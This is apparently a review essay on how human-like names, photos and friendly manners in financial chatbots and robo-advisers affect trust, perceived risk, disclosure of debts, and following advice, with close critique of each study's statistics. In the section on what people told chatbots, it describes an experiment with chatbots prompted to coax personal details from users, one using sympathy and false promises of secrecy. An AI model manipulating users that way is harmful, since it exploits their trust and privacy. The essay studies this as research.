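| Style | Distant and procedural | Friendly, with small talk and "thinking" dots | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| Picture | A computer | A photo of a person | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.20 |
| Name | bot#156 | David | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.01 |

The name had practically no effect, and the effect of the photo was borderline. Combining all three human-like cues raised the rating by 0.57 points over the fully machine-like version. A chatbot with a photo and the name David that still wrote like a machine averaged slightly lower than the fully machine-like version, but the difference was within chance.

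The researchers also measured cognitive and affective trust, with five questions each. People who found the chatbot more human tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But neither kind of trust differed significantly between the eight versions of the chatbot. If the design had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time for cognitive trust (p = .604) and 28% of the time for affective trust (p = .275).

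It is tempting to conclude that the cues do nothing for trust, but the experiment was too small to show that. Suppose that the whole correlation with cognitive trust is causal, so that a chatbot that seems more human really does gain trust for that reason. The expected gain follows from the correlation and the two standard deviations, 0.88 for cognitive trust and 1.64 for perceived human-likeness:

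gain in cognitive trust per point of perceived human-likeness = 0.39 × 0.88 / 1.64 ≈ 0.21

gain from the friendly style = 0.21 × 0.29 ≈ 0.06 points

About 628 people saw each style. With groups of that size, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.05, which is how much it would typically vary between runs of the experiment by chance. A true effect of 0.06 would reach statistical significance in fewer than one run in four, and the researchers would need more than 6,000 people to detect it reliably. The same calculation for affective trust gives a gain of 0.12 points, which they would detect slightly less than half the time. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if seeming human does raise trust.

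The experiment was large enough to rule out big effects. A 0.2-point rise in cognitive trust from the friendly style would have been about four standard errors, which the researchers could hardly have missed. For affective trust, they would almost certainly have noticed a gain of 0.47 points, which Hildebrand and Bergner found for emoticons and acknowledgements using questions from the same original scale. But that earlier estimate was very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.9, so the true effect may always have been small. That leaves the earlier study's difference between a form and a chat, which Reani and colleagues did not test because all eight of their versions were chats.

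### Why a correlation between two impressions is weak evidence

Reani and colleagues nevertheless build their main argument on perceived human-likeness. They reason that two people can see the same photo and friendly wording, yet one feels that she is talking to a person and the other notices nothing. Trust should depend on this experience, which they call the "effective dose", so they use the rating of human-likeness as their predictor instead of the design.

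Comparing perceived human-likeness to a dose is reasonable in principle, but here the design had very little effect on it. The researchers assigned the eight versions at random, but they could not randomly assign how human-like people found them. Differences between the versions account for 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness, and the rest comes from differences between people and noise in the questionnaire.

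People who thought the chatbot human-like may therefore have differed from the others in many ways. Enjoying new technology may raise all of a person's ratings, and boredom towards the end of a 43-minute session may lower them. Trusting the chatbot may also have made people see it as more human-like. The questionnaires overlap too, since one asks how human the chatbot seemed and the other asks partly about its warmth. Any of these would produce a correlation between the two ratings even if no design change could raise trust.

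Such studies usually connect design with trust through mediation analysis. Researchers estimate how much the design changes perceived human-likeness, estimate how much trust rises with perceived human-likeness, and multiply the two. The product is the design's "indirect effect", which in this experiment would be the 0.06 points calculated above. But only the first estimate comes from random assignment. If enthusiasm for technology explained the whole relationship between perceived human-likeness and trust, the calculation would still give 0.06 points, but the real indirect effect of the friendly style would be zero. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that trust changes how risky people think the advice is. The same caution applies to the claim that seeming human changes trust.

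Hildebrand and Bergner's mediation analysis has a related weakness. They argue that the chat increased people's affective trust, which led them to invest more, but the second study measured trust after the investment game. An investor who has just put all her coins into the portfolio has a reason to say she trusts the adviser. Random assignment shows that the chat affected both the amount invested and the trust ratings, but not that trust led people to invest more.

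In setting up their model, Reani and colleagues note that small talk may make an adviser seem both kinder and less professional. A friendly style could then raise cognitive trust through human-likeness and lower it through lost authority, leaving the total about the same. That total is what matters when a saver decides whether to believe the adviser. Mediation analysis is meant to detect effects that cancel out in this way, but it can do so only if the estimate for each step is sound.

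Stronger evidence comes from researchers who changed the chatbot's behaviour and measured both perceived human-likeness and trust. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, but trust by only 0.60. Going from minimal to maximal competence had no significant effect on human-likeness but raised trust by 2.31 points. The chatbot seemed more human both when it showed that it understood the user's feelings and when it appeared to share them, but only showing understanding increased trust, by about half a point.

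The qualities that make a chatbot seem human are mostly not the ones that make people trust it. The comparison somewhat favors competence, because a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent gives bad answers and people are right to distrust it. The 58 participants in this part of the experiment also tried nine combinations of warmth and competence one after another, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. Still, warmth did affect trust, and as with human-likeness, nearly all of the effect came between the minimal and medium settings.

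Perceived competence may matter less in other settings. Dolan reports that in Hermann and Alberhasky's $10,000 scenario, affective trust was a stronger predictor than cognitive trust of whether people would follow the advice. This may be because a comparison with one's partner makes feelings more important.

### Perceived risk and financial knowledge

Trust matters to regulators partly because people who trust an adviser may underestimate the danger of its advice. Reani and colleagues therefore asked participants how risky it would be to follow the chatbot's recommendation. They conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. However, participants who found the chatbot more human tended to rate its recommendation as slightly riskier (a raw correlation of 0.10).

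Reani and colleagues reconcile the two by separating the part of the relationship that involves cognitive trust from the rest. People who found the chatbot more human had more cognitive trust, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk. Among people with the same level of cognitive trust, those who found the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk. They suggest that a chatbot that is almost but not quite human may make people uneasy, or that an emotional tone may sound like selling.

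The balance between these parts depended on how much participants thought they knew about finance. The table shows how perceived risk changed with each additional point of perceived human-likeness. It leaves out affective trust, which had a small and unreliable relationship with risk.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through cognitive trust | Directly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
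| High | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

People who rated their knowledge as low perceived slightly less risk when the chatbot seemed more human to them, while those who rated it as high perceived slightly more. The differences are tiny, but they fit the worrying pattern one might expect, in which a human-seeming chatbot would reassure the people least able to check its advice. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points, so even if every relationship in the table were causal, it would lower perceived risk among less knowledgeable people by less than 0.02 points on a 7-point scale.

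The difference between the two groups is also fragile, because the evidence that the direct relationship with risk depends on knowledge varies with the statistical model. The difference was not significant in the main regression, and in other versions of the analysis it fell just above or below the usual threshold for significance. The finding that knowledge weakens the relationship between human-likeness and trust was more robust. Each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.25 points more cognitive trust among people with low knowledge and 0.17 points more among people with high knowledge.

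Participants rated their own knowledge, and some who claimed to know a lot may only have been confident, so the result doesn't show that experts see through the friendly manner. Those who gave themselves high ratings also found the chatbot more human and had considerably more affective trust in it than those who gave themselves low ratings. An adviser that relaxed its warnings for self-declared experts, assuming they are harder to sway, could be relaxing them for overconfident users.

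### A trust game in six countries

The experiments so far rely heavily on ratings, but in their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also had people risk money on a chatbot. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly assigned them to four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions had a human icon, a local equivalent of the name Alex, informal language and uneven response times. The other two had a robot icon, neutral language and steady, fast replies. Within each pair, one version was warm, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions, and the other kept to facts. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

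After the conversation, each person received 100 points worth real money and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many of them to return. Someone who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. The person ended with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, and 60 if it returned nothing. Because people risked losing money by sending points, the number they sent is a measure of their trust in the chatbot.

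The most human-like version seemed more human than the least human-like one, by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale, but people sent the two versions almost the same amount. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test showed that any true difference was smaller than 0.20, the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. Across the six countries combined, people also did not say they trusted the more human-like chatbot more.

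This experiment can answer the question that Reani and colleagues' sample was too small to settle. The design raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.32 standard deviations. If the correlations from the investment chatbot applied here and were fully causal, cognitive trust should have risen by 0.39 × 0.32 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations, and affective trust by 0.59 × 0.32 ≈ 0.19. The margin of error around the game's result reaches only about 0.12, so the larger predicted gain is well outside it and the smaller one is just outside. At least part of the correlation between seeming human and being trusted probably has nothing to do with design.

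The game may measure a different kind of trust, which would weaken that inference. The researchers told players that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. A player who took this literally had no reason to send anything, however capable the chatbot seemed, so the game mostly measures how generous players expect the chatbot to be. That is still relevant to an adviser whose provider earns commission, but it has less to do with whether the adviser can work out a sensible savings plan.

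Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust stayed the same because the human-like versions did not seem more capable. Neither ratings of competence and intelligence nor people's sense that the chatbot shared their goals changed significantly. This explanation agrees with the much larger effect of competence in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. It may also explain why Hildebrand and Bergner's chat did so much better than their form, if people thought a program that could hold a conversation was more advanced, but Hildebrand and Bergner did not measure that.

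Users of the most human-like version did send more messages than users of the least human-like one, by 0.25 standard deviations. The chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, and each may have led the other to write more. A firm that wants customers to keep using its app might add a name and a friendly manner for this reason alone. But more conversation doesn't necessarily mean more advice, and in some experiments investors asked a human-like robo-adviser for advice less often.

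The six-country average hides some differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more likely to say they trusted the chatbot, would use it again and could see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the name, icon and informal language but without the warmth lowered all three. Japan is often thought to be unusually comfortable with human-like machines, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may make Japanese users quicker to notice when the imitation is false.

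These national results are tentative, as the researchers acknowledge. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers also compared three human-like versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about five would appear significant even if human-like design had no effect anywhere. The Brazilian and Japanese results each form a consistent pattern, which makes pure chance less likely, but some of that consistency may arise because several questions measure nearly the same thing. A bank with customers in both countries would be wise to test its adviser in each before assuming that one design suits both.

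The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance, but an upload error kept them from formally registering it before they collected the data. Three of the four work at Google, which sells chatbots of this kind, and the fourth worked there during the study. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt a result this close to zero in a sample of this size, and the data are public.

A bigger difficulty is that the result may not apply to financial advice. Participants talked about everyday subjects such as food, so they had no recommendation to weigh and nothing to lose during the conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that people seeking financial guidance may respond differently. The study also used only text, and a voice or a moving face might have a stronger effect. The little evidence on voice in financial decisions doesn't support this. NIM's *Do anthropomorphic chatbots influence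 our financial decision making* summarizes experiments at the Nuremberg institute where Kaiser and colleagues tested eye contact. It reports that giving a chatbot a voice had no effect when people chose microloans to invest in. It adds that a chatbot with a strong social presence can put users off if they feel it is watching them.

The participants in the trust game also had just one short conversation with the chatbot. They had never used it before and had no reason to expect to use it again. Affective trust between people usually takes time to develop, and a customer may use the same banking assistant for years.

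## What people reveal to a human-like adviser

Financial advice depends on what users say about their income, debts, goals and ability to bear losses. A robo-adviser scores these answers, so a user who exaggerates how calm he is about falling markets to sound experienced gets a portfolio with too much in shares. An LLM adviser has no scoring table, but its advice still varies with what people write. Blumberg (2026) describes a simulation in which prompts written by women, or by people who knew less about finance, produced recommendations that led to less wealth.

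Users who tell an adviser too little get unsuitable advice, and those who tell it too much expose themselves for no benefit. For example, an adviser needs information about a user's gambling habit to recommend a savings plan, but not the name of the casino.

Many people withhold personal information from human staff, usually because they are embarrassed or fear being judged. *Why People Tell AI About Their Debt* (Butcher, 2026) cites a finding by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, based on FCA work, that 58% of vulnerable customers do not tell their financial provider about their circumstances. Butcher is an AI consultant and has a professional interest in the idea that software would do better, but the figure concerns ordinary customer service.

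### A borrower with an unmentioned card debt

Suppose a borrower tells an adviser that she has a student loan at 5% interest, some emergency savings and $500 a month left after her bills. The adviser suggests putting the $500 into an index fund with an expected return of 6% a year, since that is slightly more than she would save by repaying the loan early. She has not mentioned her $6,000 credit card debt, at 2% interest a month, because she spent the money on clothes and holidays. Her bills include the $120 monthly interest on the card but no repayment of the debt, so it never shrinks.

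If the adviser had information about the card, it would recommend that she pay it off before investing anything. She would then pay $620 a month, the spare $500 plus the $120 she already pays, and clear the debt in the eleventh month. After that, she would put the money into the fund.

| After 12 months | Card debt unmentioned | Card debt known |
|---|---|---|
| Card interest paid | $1,440 | $736 |
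| Still owed on the card | $6,000 | $0 |
| Value of the fund | $6,168 | $705 |
| Fund minus card debt | $168 | $705 |

The omission costs her $537 in the first year, even if the fund performs as expected. The cost then grows, because she is still paying 24% a year to hold an investment that earns about 6%. The original advice was reasonable for the person she described, so an adviser could score perfectly on a benchmark and still give it.

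Linked accounts would show the debt only if she links the card. They would not show a loan from her brother, and a cash withdrawal looks the same whether she spends it on groceries or betting.

### Fear of judgement and rapport

Psychologists offer two explanations of why people might confide in a machine, with opposite implications for design. The first is that people hide embarrassing facts because they fear judgement, and a machine does not seem to judge them. If so, making the machine more human-like should make people more guarded. The second is that people open up to a listener who seems interested in them and reveals something in return, in which case human-like design should make them confide more.

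But rapport may have a cost. People who feel they are talking to somebody may also want to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. They might talk more and still shade the truth. The explanations lead to different predictions about three things that people often hide:

| | Fear of judgement | Rapport | Wish to look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | Users admit overspending more readily to a plain machine, but unavoidable medical debts make little difference | Users tell a human-like adviser more about any debt, including how it arose | Users mention the debt to a human-like adviser but understate it |
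| Gambling losses | A plain machine has its biggest advantage, because the shame is greatest | Users mention them once they feel comfortable with a human-like adviser | Users describe them as entertainment |
| Financial ignorance | Users ask a plain machine basic questions | Encouragement helps users admit that they are confused | Users claim to understand and overrate their knowledge |

### The virtual interviewer of 2014

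The best-known evidence on judgement comes from health. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reported an experiment in which an animated woman interviewed people about their mood and sleep. She nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her and others that a person in another room did. A human operator actually ran some of the interviews, independently of what participants were told.

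The researchers recruited 239 people and analysed 154, after excluding those who misidentified who controlled the interviewer and those whose operator had learned what they had been told. People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.54 against 18.61. They also scored lower on a questionnaire about trying to look good, at 56.29 against 59.76. Who really controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score. The paper reports the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39.

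Both scores come from questionnaires completed after the interview, so they don't measure how much people revealed. USC, the team's university, reported in its account of a paper led by Lucas that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

Everyone in the experiment saw the same human-like face, but those who thought a computer was behind it felt less judged than those who thought a person was. A face and a sympathetic manner may therefore do little harm as long as users remember they are dealing with a machine. A notice that the adviser is an AI might even make some users more candid.

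Later work with soldiers suggests that a human-like interviewer can encourage more disclosure than privacy alone. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual human than on a standard survey or an anonymous one. A second study with 132 service members also found more disclosure to the virtual human than on the anonymous survey. However, the virtual human asked its questions in conversation, and that alone may encourage more disclosure than a checklist.

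The advantage may not last. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients' wish to look good grew over repeated sessions with a virtual human but shrank with a text-based system.

### Embarrassing debts in finance

The closest financial evidence compares an AI adviser with a human one. *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, by Vereckey, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human unless it was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied both embarrassment and the advisers' skill, and each could shift people's choice towards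 AI.

Those choices were about imaginary problems. In the remaining experiment, people described a real embarrassing financial or technical problem to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more for revealing more. Two reviewers scored how directly people admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they justified themselves. People justified themselves to humans 33% of the time and to AI 15% of the time.

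That supports the idea that people feel less judged by AI, but the figures measure excuses, not how much people revealed. Some excuses are also useful to an adviser. "I lost my job in March" may be an attempt to save face, but it changes the advice. Paying people to be open gave them a reason to confess to either adviser, so it may have hidden a larger difference in what they would normally tell each one.

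Other comparisons show no general preference for machines. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI phoned people and asked about sensitive subjects, including their finances. Most said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with it as with a human interviewer, but none in the first survey and only six in the second said they were more comfortable. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites the same team's earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. None of these studies tested whether an AI adviser loses its advantage when it has a human name and manner.

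### Emma and XRO23

Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) varied the human-likeness of a financial chatbot in *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns*, but they measured willingness to disclose rather than actual disclosure. They asked 410 British adults to imagine that their own bank had launched a chatbot. For 191 of them, it was XRO23, a secure and accurate financial expert. For the other 219, it was Emma, who had the same abilities but was also polite, recognised the customer's feelings and offered encouragement such as "You're doing great, carry on".

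Emma gave a stronger impression of human contact, but people did not trust Emma more or worry less about privacy. They were less willing to share their account number, sort code (which identifies a British bank branch) or details of their regular payments. Yet they were more willing to link their bank account to Emma, which would also reveal those payments.

The contradiction may be due to chance, because the researchers made 21 comparisons (nine pieces of information and 12 tasks). The differences for account number and sort code remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but those for payments and account linking do not.

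People seem to treat information a thief could use, such as an account number, differently from information that is embarrassing, such as an old gambling debt. In the health survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, respondents were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive facts about their health than details that identified them. People's reluctance to give Emma a sort code is therefore a poor guide to whether they would tell her about a debt.

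### What people actually told chatbots

The largest recent experiment that counted real disclosures used ordinary conversation instead of financial advice. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot simply chatted.
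- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefits chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked for information.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances that it would not judge and would keep secrets.

Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. The benign chatbot collected almost nothing, the reciprocal one significantly more, and the direct and user-benefits ones the most. The reciprocal chatbot's lead over the benign one may not be due to rapport, because the benign one rarely asked for anything. The user-benefits chatbot is a fairer comparison, because it asked about as often as the reciprocal one and its instructions lacked only the social touches. On that comparison, rapport reduced how much people revealed.

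It also seems to have made their answers more truthful, which matters more for financial advice than the number of answers. Users of the direct and user-benefits chatbots were more likely to say they had given false or incomplete information. The researchers checked the conversations, mostly against recruitment records, and could confirm that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had used the direct or user-benefits chatbot, four the reciprocal one and three the benign one.

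The gap might be smaller in finance, because people who ask for help with a budget expect questions about their debts. Users of the two more demanding chatbots thought the questions were less relevant to the conversation. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and mentioned income less often.

Zhan and colleagues also tried an optional form that offered a more personal chat in return for information. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who used the three chatbots that asked for information. A robo-adviser's questionnaire is compulsory, so a bank should not expect as large a gain in disclosure from replacing it with a chat.

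Direct questions also mattered more than rapport in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), where people worked on a task with a robot that revealed either a lot or a little about itself. A direct question from the robot multiplied the odds of a more revealing reply by about five. Contrary to the idea that openness invites openness, people revealed less overall to the robot that talked more about itself (coefficient −0.46, p = .042). If the model takes the usual form, that difference applies to remarks people volunteered and almost vanishes in their answers to the robot's questions.

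Text conversations have produced the opposite result. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which 492 people exchanged personal answers with a human or an AI. The AI's answers disclosed more about "itself", and people felt closer to it than to real humans, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. The Debrief reports that participants also revealed more in return. A financial firm could not honestly copy this, because customers should know they are talking to software, and software has no debts or regrets of its own to disclose.

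### Names and faces

Experiments on simpler cues have had conflicting results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one in which a chatbot appeared as a small photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People gave broader and deeper answers when they saw the woman's photo. *From robots to chatbots* summarises a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue.

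Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, found that people disclosed more to a chatbot with a human name than to one called D12. The researchers had also introduced the named chatbot as a human, so the name may have contributed little. The study had only 22 participants, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.

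Opposing effects could explain some of this disagreement. *Talking surveys* compared a text chatbot with a lifelike talking figure. On average, people made about the same number of disclosures to each, but they revealed a great deal in more of the conversations with the figure. The researchers suggest that rapport encouraged some people to open up, while the human face made others want to look good. The review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people who used a more human-like survey chatbot reported more self-disclosure and also showed more social desirability bias.

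With that combination, the borrower with the card debt could have a long, friendly conversation about money and say only that she owes "a bit" on a card. The adviser would have more text but not the $6,000 figure it needs. Counting disclosures would make this conversation look like a success, so a useful experiment would compare what people say with their bank records. None of these experiments did that, and none asked specifically about gambling losses.

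### Who receives the information

People may confide more in an AI they regard as a friend, but, as Kadambi and colleagues point out, the information goes to a company. A customer who tells Emma about a gambling loss is telling the bank, which might also be deciding whether to lend to that customer.

Credit One Bank's survey *51% of US Consumers Expect AI to Replace Financial Advisors* found that privacy and security were the most common worry, named by 36%, and that 41% of men and 25% of women would be comfortable sharing their full financial data with AI. But in conversation, a friendly manner may lead people to set that worry aside. The reciprocal chatbot in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues promised confidentiality while collecting personal details, yet people trusted it about as much as the benign one. The investors in Hildebrand and Bergner's study did connect the adviser with the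 firm behind it, but the chat made them think better of the firm.

Vereckey reports So's view that AI loses its appeal as a non-judgemental listener if customers fear that a human will eventually read what they wrote. A firm that wants customers to be candid therefore has a commercial reason to limit who can see their conversations, and to tell them about those limits.

It could also let customers remove details afterwards. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive subject with a chatbot, and many revealed more than they needed to. Those who could edit the transcript with AI help disclosed fewer identifying details, and their interviews were no less useful. A borrower could likewise keep the size of a debt in her record but delete the name of the relative she owes.

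A chatbot's memory may also affect candour. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as a companion who remembered past conversations with one presented as a stranger each time. People were more comfortable with the stranger when the first conversation was about feelings. That difference disappeared when the first conversation was about facts, and people then enjoyed the companion more. An adviser that remembers its customers might therefore do better asking about rent and income before gambling.

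## Do people ask for and follow advice from a human-like adviser?

Many assistants give no advice until a user asks. A robo-adviser with a compulsory questionnaire gives a portfolio to everyone who finishes the form, but Erica and ChatGPT mostly wait for a question, so a customer who never asks whether to sell her shares gets no opinion about them. Human-like design could affect asking for advice and following it in opposite ways. People may find it easier to accept a suggestion from a friendly character than from a bare table, but harder to ask that character the same basic question for the fourth time.

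### Following an AI that has no persona

People often follow AI advice that comes without a name, a face or a friendly manner, but they rarely follow all of it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension pot among eleven products. The employees then saw a recommended portfolio, learned that an AI had produced it, and could revise their choice. The researchers randomly gave each employee either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, both leading models in spring 2024, when the experiment took place.

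Of these savers, 81% revised their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested adjustment. Across the whole sample, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 80% in shares and the other 40%, the savers' final holdings would have differed by about 15 percentage points. Adding a short explanation of the portfolio made no detectable difference.

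The task had no single correct answer, so it is hard to say whether these savers relied on the AI too much or too little. The aggressive recommendation led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but the return per unit of risk did not detectably change. Still, an AI adviser doesn't need to be human-like to influence people's pension decisions.

### Naming a robo-adviser

A first name can make people less willing to follow a robo-adviser. In *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021) gave investors a recommendation from a named or unnamed adviser, either human or robo. Investors were less likely to rely on the robo-adviser if it had a name, but more likely to rely on the human adviser if he had one. According to Klement, in *Don’t name your robo-adviser*, the participants were 108 students and the robo-adviser was called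 Charles.

If the four groups were equal, each had 27 students. An experiment that small can reliably detect the effect of a name only if the effect is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

In a second experiment, Hodge and colleagues found that the effect of naming a robo-adviser depended on how complex its task seemed. Investors again relied less on a named adviser than on an unnamed one when the task seemed complex, but they relied more on the named one when the task seemed simple, such as deciding whether to rebalance a portfolio.

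*The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (2018), the working paper that preceded the article, attributes the first result to credibility. Human characteristics made a human adviser more credible and a robo-adviser less so, and investors followed the advisers they found credible. Task complexity could explain why, since people may expect a machine to be better than a person at difficult calculations, and a name like Charles may weaken that expectation. The machine's precision matters less on a simple task, so the name can make the adviser more appealing with little downside.

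Klement, who used to work at UBS with Daniel Kalt, the model for the bank's avatar, suggests that a humanised robo-adviser "simply feels like a cheat". The reversal fits the credibility explanation better, because if people disliked the name for seeming deceptive, they should have disliked it on simple tasks too. Credibility might also explain why Hermann and Alberhasky's participants responded well to a robo-adviser called Alex, since a choice between two funds may have seemed simple to them.

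In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants trusted a human adviser and a robo-adviser called FinBot about equally and invested similar amounts with each, although they considered the human slightly more dependable. They were not investing their own money. The paper describes the name FinBot as not very human-like and the result as consistent with the work of Hodge and colleagues, who also found no overall preference for human advisers.

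The 2018 working paper also found that after investors learned that the recommendation had done worse than other options, their reliance on later recommendations fell most for the plain robo-adviser and the humanised human adviser. Investors had been most willing to follow these two at first, so reliance on them may have fallen most simply because it started higher. People may also forgive a human-like robo-adviser more readily, but *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023) cites customer-service research in which human-like chatbots raised people's expectations and then received more of the blame when something went wrong.

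### Human-likeness in an investment consultation

Choosing investments is a fairly complex task, so the credibility explanation predicts that a human-like chatbot will lose credibility when it advises on them. *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Investment Decision-Making with Robo-Advisor Chatbots* (Morana, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2020) tested several degrees of human-like design on 183 people in a laboratory. More human-like versions gave a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with somebody. People who found the chatbot more trustworthy were also more likely to follow its recommendation.

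Social presence had no detectable direct effect on whether people would follow the recommendation, but it had a positive indirect effect through trust. That conflicts with the working paper's account, in which human-like features make a robo-adviser less credible and therefore less persuasive. The results may differ because the consultation seemed simple to participants, or because a whole conversation creates trust that a name alone does not.

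Neither experiment is conclusive. Even if Morana and colleagues had used only two groups, they could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Their indirect effect also has the same weakness as the mediation analyses by Reani and colleagues and by Hildebrand and Bergner, because researchers can randomly assign a design but not how much each person trusts it. *Investment Decisions with Robo-Advisors* (Adam, Toutaoui and colleagues, 2019), an online experiment with 278 people, found that human-like words and pictures increased the amount people invested by strengthening social presence, but social presence was not randomly assigned either. Suggesting a personalised amount to invest increased investment directly, so a suggested amount may be at least as persuasive as a human-like design.

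### A trading game with a known best strategy

Back and colleagues studied both whether people ask for advice and what they do with it. They built a game in which they knew the best strategy, so they could tell whether asking for advice would help. Each player started with 2,000 units of play money, later convertible into euros, and could trade six assets over ten rounds. Every asset started at a price of 100 and rose by 6% or fell by 5% each round. The chance of a rise was 60% for the best asset and 40% for the worst. Players knew these chances but not which asset had which.

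An asset with a 60% chance of rising gains 0.6 × 6% − 0.4 × 5% = 1.6% a round on average, while one with a 40% chance loses 0.6%. The asset whose price has risen most is the most likely to be the best, so a player should buy it and sell the others. The adviser in the game always recommended this.

Many investors do the reverse. The disposition effect is people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost value. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman described it in 1985, and one explanation is that selling at a loss means admitting that the purchase was a mistake. An independent adviser could make that admission easier. Back and colleagues measured the effect as the difference between two proportions:

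disposition effect = units sold at a gain / all units the player could have sold at a gain − units sold at a loss / all units the player could have sold at a loss

Suppose an investor holds ten shares worth more than she paid (winners) and ten worth less (losers). If she sells four winners and one loser, her disposition effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The measure runs from −1 to 1. The best strategy in this game was to sell losers and keep winners, which gave an average of −0.45.

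The first study took place in a laboratory with 195 people, mostly students, and the researchers analysed data from 193 of them. About half traded alone, and the rest could type questions to a robo-adviser. The adviser had a picture of a person, called itself Charles, used "I" and could answer "How are you?"

The average disposition effect was 0.06 without an adviser and −0.07 with Charles, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from selling more losers. Players sold 23% of their possible losses with Charles and 14% without him. Average profit rose from about 60 units to 137, worth an extra 18 cents in pay. A human-like adviser with good advice was therefore better than none, although 20 of the 96 people with access to Charles never asked for a recommendation.

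### Charles against a button

In the second study, 407 people played online, and the researchers analysed data from 388 of them. One version of the adviser was again Charles. The other had no name, picture or conversation, only a button labelled "Recommendation". Both gave the same advice. Half of the players in each group received it only on request, and the others received it at the start of every round.

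| | Charles, on request | Button, on request | Charles, automatic | Plain, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 95 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Recommendations per player | 3.14 | 5.51 | 10.77 | 10.76 |
| Disposition effect | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Final portfolio, in units | 2,118 | 2,097 | 2,126 | 2,143 |

When players had to ask for recommendations, those with Charles asked for 43% fewer than those with the button. Of the players with Charles, 29.5% never asked, compared with 12.5% of those with the button. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Players with Charles also had a slightly worse disposition effect, but this gap disappeared when the advice arrived automatically.

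The evidence that players traded worse because of Charles is much weaker. The gap in the disposition effect was 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.04, and the test of whether the gap depended on having to ask was significant only at the 10% level. Players with Charles finished about 20 units ahead of those with the button, so there was no sign of a financial loss, but the game was too short to show one reliably. In the first study, an improvement of 0.13 in the disposition effect came with 77 extra units, so a gap of 0.06 might cost about 35 units, which is less than the standard error of about 41.

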